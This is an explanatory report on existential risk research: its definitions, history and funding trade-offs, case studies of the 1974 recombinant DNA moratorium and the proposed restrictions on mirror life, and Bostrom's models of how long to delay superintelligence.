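# Trade-offs in existential risk research: caution, accountability and independence

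## The field, its institutions and its three trade-offs

Existential risk studies is an academic field that examines threats to human survival and ways to reduce them. It took shape after about 2000, mostly at universities in Britain and the United States. Its subjects include nuclear war, engineered pandemics, climate change, asteroid impacts and artificial intelligence. Campaigners, charities and some government bodies work on the same threats outside the universities. Three trade-offs recur in this work. Caution about a dangerous activity can deprive people of its benefits. Holding researchers and institutions to account can discourage open debate. The money and access that the work depends on can compromise its independence.

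### Two definitions of existential risk

In its narrow sense, existential risk means only the risk of human extinction. The US Congress wrote this definition into Title 6 of the U.S. Code in 2022. The code uses a separate term, global catastrophic risk, for disasters that would merely "significantly harm or set back human civilization."

Academics have mostly used a wider sense. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom included any outcome that would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth "or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Potential here means roughly what humanity and its descendants could still become. His restated definition in *Existential Risk* (2013) refers to "premature" extinction, a helpful addition because the species will end at some point whatever anyone does.

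A permanent worldwide dictatorship is an existential catastrophe on the wide definition but not on the narrow one. The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, describes an oppressive regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the whole world, so that most people from then on live badly. Humanity survives, but most of what the future could have held is lost. Even on the wide definition, the regime has to be permanent to count. Bostrom excluded a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade, horrible as it would be, because humanity could eventually recover from it. People living under a worldwide dictatorship could not be certain whether it was permanent.

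Greaves argues that human extinction need not be a catastrophe if our successors, biological or artificial, are as intelligent and as capable of feeling as we are, and live well.

### From the atomic scientists to AI safety

Human-caused extinction became a serious scientific concern with the atomic bomb. Beard and Bronson (2023), in *A Brief History of Existential Risk*, trace the movement that followed to Manhattan Project scientists who stayed in Chicago when others left to build the bomb at Los Alamos. The Chicago scientists helped advance the Franck report of June 1945, which predicted a nuclear arms race and argued against a surprise attack on Japan. Members of the group later founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* to educate the public, and played a large part in the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which set up in Washington to be near decision-makers. The Pugwash conferences,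 which kept scientists talking across the Cold War divide, began in 1957.

Most of these people were worried about a danger their own science had produced, and they took it up alongside their ordinary work. Institutes devoted to existential risk in general came half a century later. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005; it has since closed. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute followed in 2011, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2011 or 2012 (accounts differ), and the Future of Life Institute in 2014. Some organisations concentrated on artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, originally the Singularity Institute, was an early one, and the Centre for Human Compatible AI opened in 2016. People now also work on AI safety inside AI companies and at third-party evaluators, which are outside organisations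 that test a company's models or examine its safety practices. They resemble the Chicago physicists more than the Oxford philosophers in that they work close to the people building the technology they worry about, and some of them help to build it.

The academic field remains small. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, searched the Scopus database for "existential risk" and found 455 documents up to 2024. Authors in the United States and Britain accounted for about 65% of the publications they mapped, and authors in Africa for about 1%. They rightly call the exercise crude. The phrase also appears in work on quite different subjects, and much of the field's output circulates as forum posts and shared documents that no database indexes.

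*Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) sorts the field's history up to 2020 into three "waves". The first, which it dates from Bostrom's 2002 paper, grew out of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, together with a utilitarian wish to create as much well-being as possible. The second came with effective altruism, from about 2009. The third brought in disaster researchers, environmental scientists and policy scholars, who share no single ethical theory. They ask how weaknesses in connected systems could turn a modest shock into a global collapse. The waves overlap, and many scholars have moved between them. Beard and Torres place themselves in the third, which may bias their criticism of the other two.

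Effective altruism is a movement that seeks to do the most good with given resources. It started partly from Peter Singer's argument that a stranger's distance does not weaken the duty to help. The philosopher Toby Ord co-founded an early organisation, Giving What We Can, after deciding to give away a significant share of his income. At first effective altruists raised money mainly for work on global poverty, such as fighting malaria. But they also compared causes by how important, neglected and tractable each was, and some concluded that the largest gains lay in the far future.

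That conclusion is longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. The case for it rests on how many people could live in the future. Carl Sagan calculated that if humanity survives on Earth for another ten million years, some 500 trillion people could live. If so, an action that lowers the chance of losing that future by one in a million adds 500 million lives in expectation, more than almost any charity could save. Critics reply that people who may never exist have no such claim on us, or that results like these show the method is wrong.

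Effective altruists paid for much of the field's growth, supporting existing institutes and helping to found new ones, including the Cambridge centre. Beard and Torres estimated that a large portion of the field's scholars, "maybe a significant majority", were effective altruists with longtermist convictions. Funders and the researchers they supported therefore often shared a moral outlook.

### Caution and its cost

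The trade-off over caution arises when an activity could cause a catastrophe but could also bring benefits. Its opportunity cost is the benefit that people lose, or get later, when the activity is delayed, restricted or abandoned for safety's sake. The clearest example is a moratorium, an agreed temporary halt to a kind of research or development. Caution protects the people whom an accident would harm, which for an existential risk means everyone alive and perhaps everyone who might live later. It holds back benefits from those who would gain if the work went ahead, such as patients waiting for a treatment or scientists whose careers depend on it. One person can belong to both groups, since a new pathogen could kill a patient who is waiting for a treatment.

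Beard and Bronson, who advocate caution, still call it "disquieting" to argue for roadblocks against risks that are sometimes merely theoretical, given how much good technology has done. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy proposed that humanity stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge altogether. Many of the field's institutes began from nearly the opposite premise, that humanity needed the dangerous technologies to reach a safer future and had to learn to develop them safely. On that view, delay may sacrifice safety as well as convenience or profit.

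Two people may agree on every fact about a proposed ban on a technology and still disagree about whether it lowers existential risk, because they define existential risk differently. Bostrom's 2002 classification includes a "crunch", in which human life goes on but never develops beyond its present form. By that standard, permanently renouncing a technology could itself be an existential catastrophe. On the narrow definition, which counts only extinction, renouncing it could be an existential catastrophe only if the technology turned out to be needed to prevent extinction.

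### Accountability and open debate

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, the political scientist Mark Bovens describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and the forum it answers to. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum that cannot impose consequences does not hold the actor accountable.

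A demand for accountability is vague unless it specifies who answers to whom, and for what. A researcher might answer to an employer, an institute to its university, and a company to a court. They may answer for their claims (whether the evidence supports them), their conduct (whether they followed the rules and treated people decently) or the effects of their work, intended or not. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* similarly distinguishes procedures, performance and outcomes.

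Penalties that suit bad conduct can do damage when institutions apply them to claims. Honest researchers have little to fear if an institute dismisses a colleague for faking data, but if it dismisses one for an unwelcome estimate, others will keep their estimates to themselves. Lawyers call this a chilling effect, in which people hold back lawful speech because they fear the consequences. Accountability gives a remedy to people who rely on the claims or suffer from the conduct, but it can also silence speakers with unwelcome views and deprive listeners who might have learned from them. A junior critic of a powerful institute has a stake in both sides of this trade-off, since she wants the institute to be held accountable but fears it will punish her for criticizing it.

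It is also hard to hold people accountable for claims about extinction, because accountability normally comes after the fact, and after an extinction nobody would be left to judge them. Even forecasts of lesser disasters can take generations to check. In 2003 the astronomer Martin Rees put the odds of present civilisation surviving the century at no better than fifty-fifty. Beard and Torres consider that number of little scientific value but credit it with drawing attention to the subject, while Beard and Bronson write that later events have borne out such pessimism. Beard co-wrote both chapters, and Rees co-edited the book containing the more favourable one. This is a difficulty even if everyone acts in good faith, because most of the century remains, and until it ends Rees's claim can be judged only on his reasons, mostly by colleagues.

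There is even less agreement about whom the field as a whole should answer to. Its members say they work for the benefit of all humanity, but they have consulted only a small part of it. *Seven Questions for Existential Risk Studies* (2022), an article from within the field, lists representation and accountability among the matters still under debate.

### Independence and support

Independence is the ability to choose questions, reach conclusions and publish them without a funder, employer or host being able to prevent or punish any of these. A researcher can have some of these freedoms but not others.

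Donors can influence what a field studies without interfering with its findings. If a donor pays only for work on artificial intelligence, none of that money supports research on volcanoes. Beard and Torres describe a milder version of this, in which effective altruists' criteria directed effort towards AI and biological threats, partly because others had neglected them. That may well have been the right priority, but researchers who disagreed with it had fewer sources of funding.

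Researchers' conclusions can be influenced without anyone telling them what to conclude. A conflict of interest exists when what someone or their employer stands to gain could sway that person's judgement, even if it doesn't. A more concrete issue is that a company giving outsiders access to its systems can include in the contract a right to review what they publish.

This trade-off is between support and trust, and researchers need both. Funders and hosts supply salaries, data and access, without which much of the research would not happen. Readers and governments must decide how far to trust the results. Beard and Torres raise the possibility that people have censored their own criticisms of effective altruism and of the field for fear that resources would go elsewhere. It is hard to know how often this happens, because unwritten criticisms leave no record.

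### Telling a real trade-off from an apparent one

People often claim that a trade-off exists because it suits them. A trade-off is real if every workable arrangement that yields more of one good yields less of the other. We can test a claimed trade-off by trying to name a rule that would secure both goods, that the people involved could have adopted at the time, and that does not simply shift the burden onto someone else. If there is such a rule, the trade-off is only apparent.

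Suppose a laboratory has a vaccine ready during an outbreak that kills a hundred people a week. A further safety study would take ten weeks and show whether the vaccine has a rare but fatal side effect. A thousand people may die during the wait, but vaccinating now would expose millions to an unknown danger. The laboratory could reduce the loss by speeding up the study or vaccinating those at highest risk first. But the trade-off remains as long as the study takes any time, because somebody may die waiting for it.

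A bad rule can create the appearance of a trade-off. Suppose an institute dismisses every researcher whose published forecast proves wrong. The staff stop publishing forecasts, and the director concludes that accountability and openness are incompatible. The institute could have both by requiring dated forecasts with probabilities attached and public corrections of errors, and reserving dismissal for fabrication. Readers would then have more evidence for judging the forecasters, who would have less to fear from publishing.

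Many funding arrangements create some dependence that can be avoided and some that can't. Suppose a foundation pays an institute's salaries one year at a time and can veto its papers. The foundation could agree to give up the veto without harming the research, and a five-year grant would give the staff more freedom still. But everyone at the institute would know that the foundation would decide again in the fifth year, and the institute would remain dependent on that decision unless other donors came forward.

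The field's history includes a dispute of this kind. According to Beard and Torres, scientists who worried about the dangers of their own research often opposed civil defence and famine relief, suggesting that protection against a disaster would weaken efforts to prevent it. Beard and Torres accept that such measures might not have worked, but think these scientists took an unnecessarily limited view of how to manage risk. The trade-off is real if shelters make leaders more willing to risk war. Otherwise, a country can pursue both protection and prevention within its budget.

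A decision can be bad even when the trade-off behind it was real. To judge it, one has to ask who made it and whether the people exposed to the danger or the loss had any say. One also has to ask what the deciders knew at the time, who bore the losses, and whether anyone could reverse the choice. A delay that sets a scientist back by one publication may do a patient much more harm. Scientists can lift a moratorium after a year, but that does not help a person who died during it, and nobody can recall a pathogen once it has spread.

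## Scientists who postponed their own experiments: recombinant DNA and mirror life

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from one organism to DNA from another. Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford combined the genome of SV40, a monkey virus, with genes from the bacterium *E. coli*. Stanley Cohen, also at Stanford, and Herbert Boyer in San Francisco then showed that bacteria would copy such recombinant DNA as they multiplied. SV40 can cause tumours in hamsters, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut, so an accident was easy to imagine. A harmless microbe might pick up a gene for a toxin, antibiotic resistance or cancer, and an infected technician might carry it out of the laboratory.

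### The halt of 1974 and the Asilomar conference

Recombinant DNA techniques had harmed nobody when scientists began to respond to their possible dangers. Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, traces this response to a research meeting in 1973, after which scientists wrote to the heads of the US academies asking them to study the hazard and consider guidelines. Berg took up the request and gathered a small group at MIT in April 1974. In an open letter published in *Science* on 26 July, eleven signers asked colleagues everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment until an international meeting could assess the risks: giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and joining DNA from animal viruses, including cancer viruses, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They urged caution over animal DNA in general but did not ask anyone to stop using it.

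Many scientists protested the halt but complied with it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, which describes it as the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science.

The international meeting took place over three days in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. About 150 molecular biologists attended, along with a handful of lawyers and one bioethicist. Sundaram mentions a few journalists under an effective embargo, while Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, says the news media made up more than a tenth of the participants and stresses that they were free to criticise the proceedings once the conference ended.

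The participants replaced the halt with graded rules. *Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), published that June, set out stronger containment for experiments that looked riskier. The containment included physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, and biological ones, such as bacterial strains that survive poorly outside the laboratory. Scientists were still to defer a few experiments, including those with DNA from dangerous pathogens. The US National Institutes of Health turned the recommendations into guidelines in 1976, and other countries adopted similar ones. By 1978 nobody had traced an illness to the research, and the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* looked unlikely to cause an epidemic. The institutes relaxed the guidelines that year, and by the early 1980s most recombinant experiments no longer needed special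 approval.

Sundaram calls the scientists' actions close to a textbook case of the precautionary principle, the idea that people should act against a serious possible harm without waiting for proof of it. Governments endorsed a mild version at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio, where they agreed that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone affordable protection. A stronger version requires anyone who wants to go ahead with an activity to show first that it is safe. Berg's later reasoning fell somewhere between the two. He recalled that in 1974 there was no concrete evidence of a health risk, but also none that ruled one out.

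The usual objection to the strong version of the precautionary principle is that it forbids everything, including precautions. A permanent ban on recombinant DNA could also have harmed people, by denying patients the resulting drugs, and nobody in 1975 could have proved the ban harmless. So the principle can't settle a case by itself.

### What the delay cost

The general halt lasted seven months. Berg and his co-signers had accepted from the start that colleagues would have to postpone some worthwhile experiments and might abandon others. Laboratories studying tumour viruses, including Berg's, bore most of the loss.

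The loss to patients is harder to estimate, but at worst, every medicine made with the technique arrived roughly seven months late. The first was human insulin, which US regulators approved in 1982, when diabetics already had insulin from pigs and cattle. The actual delay was probably shorter. Berg writes that useful products took longer than expected because manipulating genes turned out to be difficult, and seven more months of work on tumour viruses would not obviously have helped with that. The containment rules may well have delayed research more than the halt did, since they lasted for years and some laboratories could not start an experiment until they had built a special facility or obtained a weakened strain.

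The halt prevented no known harm. By Berg's account, researchers carried out hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments over the next thirty years without a documented hazard to public health, and the colleagues who had seen no danger were right. James Watson later said publicly that he regretted signing the 1974 letter. Berg had no such regret, and argued that scientists earned the public's trust by raising the alarm about their own work and so avoided restrictive national legislation. He may be right about the legislation, but nobody can know what Congress would have done if scientists had carried on.

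The halt also produced very little evidence about the danger, and Berg concedes that the conference had few data to go on. The reassuring evidence came afterwards, from experiments that scientists did under containment.

### Did the scientists act to keep regulators out?

Sundaram asks whether the scientists were so visibly proactive only to forestall stricter outside regulation. Berg's own account partly supports this suspicion, since he writes that the participants had a stake in moving the science forward and in not leaving others to set the rules. Money was also at stake. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes a tension between safety concerns and commercial hopes in the field then, and in November 1974, during the moratorium, Stanford and the University of California applied for a patent on the Cohen and Boyer technique.

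Berg replies that the scientists raised the issue themselves, when they had every incentive to keep quiet and no journalist or disaffected colleague was pressing them to speak. That seems a good answer to the charge of bad faith, since people who only wanted to avoid regulation would hardly have published the letter. It is less convincing as a defence of the conference, where the people who would have to obey the rules wrote them, and laboratory technicians and people living near laboratories had almost no voice.

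The organisers also left biological warfare and gene therapy off the agenda. The historian Charles Weiner, whom Sundaram quotes, complained that they had treated recombinant DNA as "a technical problem to be solved by technical means". Berg answers that these possibilities were far off and that the meeting had to concentrate on the experiments people were about to do. His answer is fair for gene therapy, which doctors did not seriously attempt until much later, but wrong about warfare. The Soviet Union was already building a secret weapons programme that would use genetic engineering, although the scientists at Asilomar probably did not know about it.

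### The warning about mirror life

Many molecules in living things are chiral, meaning they can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. All known life makes its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. Chemists can already make some of these molecules in the opposite form. A mirror organism would consist entirely of these reversed molecules. None exists, but Glickstein (2026) suggests in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that scientists might be able to create one in ten to thirty years.

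Until recently, funders regarded mirror life as an attractive goal. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), the US National Science Foundation awarded two grants totalling nearly $4 million in 2019 to design and build mirror cells. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* describes the enthusiasm of George Church and Ed Regis, whose book *Regenesis* presented mirror life as a self-contained system that would not affect the rest of nature. Industry could use it without fear of infection, and biologists could use it to study why life has its particular handedness.

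Church later changed his mind. In December 2024 he was one of 38 scientists who published a warning in *Science*. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe et al., 2024) argued that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Creating mirror bacteria had been a long-term goal for some of the group, and most had at first doubted that the risk was serious. Kate Adamala stopped her own work towards a mirror cell and told the New York Times, "We're not going to do it," as ZME Science reports.

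Adamala and colleagues worry about mirror bacteria because living things recognise one another largely by molecular shape. Immune systems might respond weakly to mirror bacteria, and the viruses and predators that normally keep bacteria in check might not control them well. Mirror bacteria could then infect many kinds of animals and plants and persist in the environment between infections. The researchers do not predict human extinction, but they cannot rule out lethal infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. New drugs might protect some patients, but nobody could treat every forest and field. The researchers also do not trust containment, because laboratories have accidents and someone else could repeat the work without the safeguards.

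The group considers the benefits small by comparison. Mirror molecules resist breakdown in the body, so they could make longer-lasting drugs, and mirror bacteria might one day produce them cheaply. But chemists can make the molecules in other ways. In *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), the World Health Organization similarly sees little to gain from the organisms beyond satisfying curiosity and technical ambition. *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* (2026) objects that most of the discussion so far has focused on the dangers rather than the benefits.

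### Molecules and organisms

Adamala and colleagues draw the line between mirror molecules and mirror organisms. They would ban research aimed at creating a mirror bacterium and ask funders to refuse it. They would also ban making a complete mirror genome, or a set of mirror proteins sufficient to build a cell. They want no new restrictions on other work with mirror DNA and proteins, and want most research on synthetic cells of ordinary handedness to continue.

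If the boundary holds, patients could have mirror drugs without anyone building a mirror bacterium, and most of the apparent trade-off goes away. The hard case is the mirror ribosome. Ribosomes are the structures in a cell that make proteins, and a mirror version could make mirror proteins more easily than chemists do now, but it would also remove one of the obstacles to mirror life. In *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026), the biosecurity expert Paul-Enguerrand Fady says that he would rather nobody made one, but that he could accept it for manufacturing outside cells if nobody ever went on to put one into a cell. That condition would be hard to guarantee, because the people who build the ribosome can't bind everyone who learns how they did it. A ban would keep the obstacle in place, but some drugs would cost more or arrive later.

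### Is it too early?

Critics of restriction say that scientists are nowhere near making a mirror organism and that the evidence of danger is thin. The US National Academies held a workshop in September 2025 at the request of a non-profit that several of the *Science* paper's authors help to run. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records participants' remarks and is not a consensus report. One speaker thought it premature to identify measures for reducing the risk. Others said that significant evidence was missing and that natural barriers might prevent a self-replicating mirror organism. GMWatch, a group that campaigns against genetic engineering, quoted harsher critics. One doctor called the 2024 statement "virtue signalling", and another critic suggested that discussing a hypothetical danger decades away lets scientists avoid harder questions about risky virus research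 going on now.

The critics' doubts about the evidence are reasonable. Ireland reports that computer simulations suggest few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria, but considers it less certain that the bacteria would escape the immune system. Some of the sugars that immune systems use to tell self from non-self already occur in nature with varying handedness. Adamala and colleagues rely partly on experiments in which mirror proteins did not reliably trigger an antibody response, but a protein is much simpler than a bacterium.

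Uncertainty doesn't show that restriction is premature, though. RAND's *Mirror Life* argues that the normal approach of managing a technology's harms as they appear would fail here, because it could already be too late to contain the first living mirror organism. Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe, whom Ireland interviewed, asks those who say it is too early what sign would tell them that it no longer was. It's a reasonable question, and the creation of a mirror organism can't be the answer. A ban now would also interrupt very little. Berg's group asked colleagues in 1974 to stop experiments they were about to do, whereas signers of a later statement write in Think Global Health that they know of nobody who still has the long-term goal of creating mirror life. A ban would become more disruptive if companies and careers grew up around the work.

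### What scientific and international bodies have decided

In February 2025, fifty years after the original conference, scientists met at Asilomar again. Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee went further and recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Several US funders said they would not pay for work aimed at mirror life. Britain's main public research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people could misuse.

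In February 2026, WHO published its questions and answers, noting that some scientists consider the mirror ribosome a red line. In March, *Mirror Life*, a publication by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, rated the risks of mirror molecules low and those of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high". It recommended a global forum to agree on red lines. Fady was disappointed that the major scientific bodies had not declared a moratorium by then, because he thought a promise not to do research that leads directly to mirror life was a simple request. Governments had not set out a policy by the end of July either, according to *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026). Scientists are holding back from creating mirror life, but this depends on the continued agreement of the people who could do the work and those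 who would pay for it.

### How the two cases compare

Neither group had seen any harm when it called for restraint. Eminent scientists' fears about recombinant DNA in 1974 came to nothing, as sceptics about mirror life can fairly point out, but one false alarm is weak evidence that the next will be false too. After Asilomar, scientists learned that recombinant DNA was safe mainly by using it, starting under strict containment and relaxing the rules as results came in. But Adamala and colleagues think no containment would be good enough for a living mirror bacterium. If they are right, scientists will have to rely on evidence from components that can't reproduce, which will always leave some doubt about the whole organism.

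The worst outcomes that people imagined from recombinant DNA in 1974 would have been irreversible, like those of mirror life. But a mirror bacterium might threaten crops and wild species as well as people, and its natural enemies might never adapt to it. The harm to patients waiting for treatments was a serious consideration in halting recombinant DNA research, because the technique came to dominate biology and had no substitute. That harm is a much smaller concern for mirror bacteria, as long as chemists can make the useful molecules without them.

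Restraint was probably easier to organise in 1974, when few laboratories had the technique and their leaders knew one another. Nobody can build a mirror organism yet, but the number of parties who could is likely to grow as costs fall. Ireland (2026) reports in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that some experts worry about a bioterrorist, a rogue state or just a curious scientist. The curious scientist is a case of the unilateralist's curse: when many well-meaning parties can each act alone, the most optimistic one decides for everybody. Suppose each of twenty capable laboratories has a one in twenty chance of wrongly concluding that a mirror bacterium is safe. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 64%. Laboratories read the same papers, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above one in twenty. RAND researchers therefore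 want the United States to involve China from the start, according to a summary carried by Homeland Security Newswire, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*. They warn against an agreement among allies only.

Mirror life has lower commercial stakes than recombinant DNA, which was about to create an industry, because no company depends on mirror bacteria. Berg doubted that the Asilomar approach would work for later controversies, which economic self-interest and religious conflict had made harder to settle. These pressures have so far had little effect on the debate over mirror organisms, but they do affect the debate over mirror molecules, and Fady reports fears in the biomedical and biotechnology sectors that restrictions would stifle innovation. The companies concerned could accept a ban on the organisms but would have good reason to fight one that extended to their drugs.

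### Designing a halt

Anyone who proposes a moratorium has to decide what it covers, how long it lasts and what would end it. The scope usually has the largest effect on how much research is lost. If five of a field's hundred research projects could lead directly to a dangerous organism, stopping those five for a year loses five project-years, while stopping the whole field loses a hundred. If no date is set for reconsidering the wider halt and it lasts four years, the loss is four hundred. A narrow halt is less safe, however, because the other ninety-five projects may make the dangerous ones more feasible. Adamala and colleagues accept some of this risk by leaving mirror proteins and synthetic cells unrestricted. That looks sensible for synthetic cells, since the National Academies' *Supporting Responsible Innovation of Synthetic Cells* (2026) found that they do not generally introduce fundamentally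 new kinds of risk.

A review date also makes it easier to resume the research. A scientist who expects a decision next spring can keep her staff and work on something else until then. If she doesn't know when or whether she can resume, she will probably let them go, sell the equipment and leave the subject, and lifting the halt later won't bring all of that back. Open-ended halts also tend to outlast their reasons, because an official who lifts one takes the blame for any accident, while the people who lose by the delay may never find out what they missed. Review dates do slip, and a 60-day pause that influenza researchers announced in 2012 lasted a year, but when a date is missed, somebody at least has to explain why.

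The organisers should make a decision on that date, and they need to settle in advance what happens if the evidence is still inconclusive. Going ahead with recombinant DNA under containment was reasonable because researchers could begin with weakened bacteria and stop if something went wrong. An automatic expiry would be reckless for mirror bacteria because the halt could end before anyone had studied the danger. A ban on the organism should continue until somebody has made the case for lifting it.

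The 2024 proposal has a clear scope, but its condition for ending is vague, because Adamala and colleagues do not specify who would judge whether the evidence was compelling, or when. They recommend regular reviews, mainly to keep the restrictions up to date as scientists find new routes to mirror life. A better design would also set dates for asking whether any restriction could be loosened, and would fund the research needed to answer. Fady's organisation has drawn up such questions. The most pressing is whether the immune system would really fail to detect a mirror bacterium, and he thinks scientists could test this without bringing mirror life any closer. After, say, five years, reviewers could use the results to decide about the ribosome, where patients might lose out from the delay. They could leave the ban on the organism in place with little loss, since hardly anyone now wants to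 build one.

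## Calculating the cost of delaying advanced AI

The moratorium on recombinant DNA delayed some experiments, and perhaps some medicines, by months. Delaying advanced AI could do far more harm, if its developers are right about what it can do. Several companies hope to build superintelligence, AI that greatly outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task. Optimists expect it to cure most diseases and perhaps stop ageing, though some of them also think it could kill everyone.

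Nick Bostrom has twice tried to work out how much would be lost through a delay. In 2003 he concluded that utilitarians should put safety ahead of speed, even if that meant an extremely long delay. In 2026 he concluded that long delays are usually a mistake for the people now alive, even when the risk of extinction is substantial. His conclusions differ mainly because he counted different people in each paper, not because he had come to think AI was safe.

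### Counting everyone who might ever live

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) assumes that an advanced civilisation could settle other stars and support an enormous population there. It considers only the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, which has roughly 10^13 stars. If ten billion people could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10^23 people at once. A century has about three billion seconds, so if a life lasts about a century, every second of delay means about 30 trillion fewer lives. Bostrom gives a more cautious figure of over ten trillion.

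That is his conservative estimate. His other estimate includes minds that run on computers. He supposes that a star's energy could power 10^42 operations per second and that a human brain needs about 10^17, which gives 10^25 minds per star and 10^38 in the supercluster. The loss is then about 10^29 lives per second of delay.

The argument also assumes that the future lives would be worth living, which Bostrom considers a modest assumption for such a capable civilisation. It further assumes that a life's value does not depend on when it is lived or how many other people exist. Given these premises, bringing space settlement forward by one second would do more good than almost any charity.

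Bostrom argues that a utilitarian should not hurry, even though delay loses value, because it loses only the beginning of a very long future, while extinction loses all of it. Galaxies last for billions of years, but suppose for simplicity that the usable future lasts one billion years and is equally valuable throughout. A delay of ten million years would lose 1% of that future, and adding one percentage point to the chance of extinction would lose the same amount in expectation. This is why Bostrom says that cutting existential risk by a single percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. By the same reasoning, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by one ten-millionth of a percentage point.

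These numbers depend heavily on how one values the future. Bostrom writes that his conclusion about delay could hold even if later benefits are discounted somewhat. But at a constant discount rate of 1% a year, a one-year delay loses about 1% of the future's value, so reducing risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of about one year instead of ten million years. Utilitarians usually reject such discounting because they think suffering is just as bad if it happens later.

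A more common objection is that we owe nothing to people who may never exist. At the end of the 2003 paper, Bostrom considered a "person-affecting" view, which gives weight only to people who exist now or will exist anyway. If nobody now alive will live to see the stars settled, each of them would lose about 40 years of life to extinction. That loss is terrible but comparable to world poverty or disease, and it no longer outweighs everything else. But if there is even a small chance that medicine will stop ageing in our lifetimes, speed also matters, because anyone who dies before then will not benefit. Someone with this view would have to balance the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe. Bostrom did not attempt the calculation at the time.

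### Counting only people now alive

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) attempts to calculate what would be lost by delaying advanced AI. Bostrom thinks building superintelligence is more like heart surgery than Russian roulette, to which other writers had compared it. A patient with severe heart disease might die on the operating table, but he will die soon without the operation, and if it succeeds he gains many healthy years. Bostrom argues that humanity is in a similar position because about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will eventually die.

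Bostrom's first model compares only launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would reduce everyone's chance of dying to that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which corresponds to a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, people can expect (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as *x* is below about 97%.

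This result depends mostly on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the break-even risk would be 33%. A higher life expectancy also doesn't by itself make a gamble attractive. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them on the spot. When a critic said that the model made a 97% risk acceptable, Bostrom replied that it showed only under what conditions life expectancy increases.

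### How long to wait

The launch-or-never model also leaves out the possibility of waiting until the technology is safer. Bostrom's second model includes it. People die at a constant rate before the launch and a much lower rate afterwards, while safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe by a fixed proportion each year. Let *p*₀ be the risk today, *r* the rate at which it falls, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ the death rates before and after a successful launch. The wait that gives people the longest life expectancy is

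*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[ *p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ],

or zero if this comes out negative.

If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is eight months. If it starts at 50%, the best wait is 9.4 years. The best wait is shorter when safety research is very slow, because waiting achieves little, or very fast, because the work is soon finished.

Bostrom then adds other considerations one at a time. Discounting future years at 3% lengthens the wait, because it reduces the value of living for centuries much more than the value of surviving the next decade. If life after the launch would be twice as good, each year of waiting gives up more. People may also care less about their thousandth year than their fiftieth, which makes them less willing to gamble the years they already expect. The table gives the resulting waits from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assuming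 the risk falls by a tenth each year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumptions | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy only | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Future years discounted at 3% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life twice as good after launch | No wait | 6.7 years |
| Extra years worth progressively less | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

These delays are less prudent than they look. With all the adjustments, the risk at launch is still about 18% in the first column and 21% in the second, so following the advice would mean accepting roughly a one in five chance of killing everyone.

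### The value of one more year

A simpler calculation, made for this report and not taken from Bostrom, helps explain these results. Suppose that a share *m* of people die each year, that a successful launch would save everyone still alive, and that a launch today has a probability *p* of killing everybody. If we wait a year, a share *m* of people will die who would have had a 1 − *p* chance of being saved by a launch today. So waiting a year helps existing people only if it lowers the risk by more than about *m*(1 − *p*).

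About 62 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the world's population. If the risk *p* is 20%, the threshold for a year's delay is 0.75% × 0.8, or 0.6 percentage points. A year of safety research would therefore justify the delay if it cut the risk from 20% to 19%, but not if it cut it only to 19.5%. By the 2003 paper's measure, the threshold for the same year would be millions of times lower.

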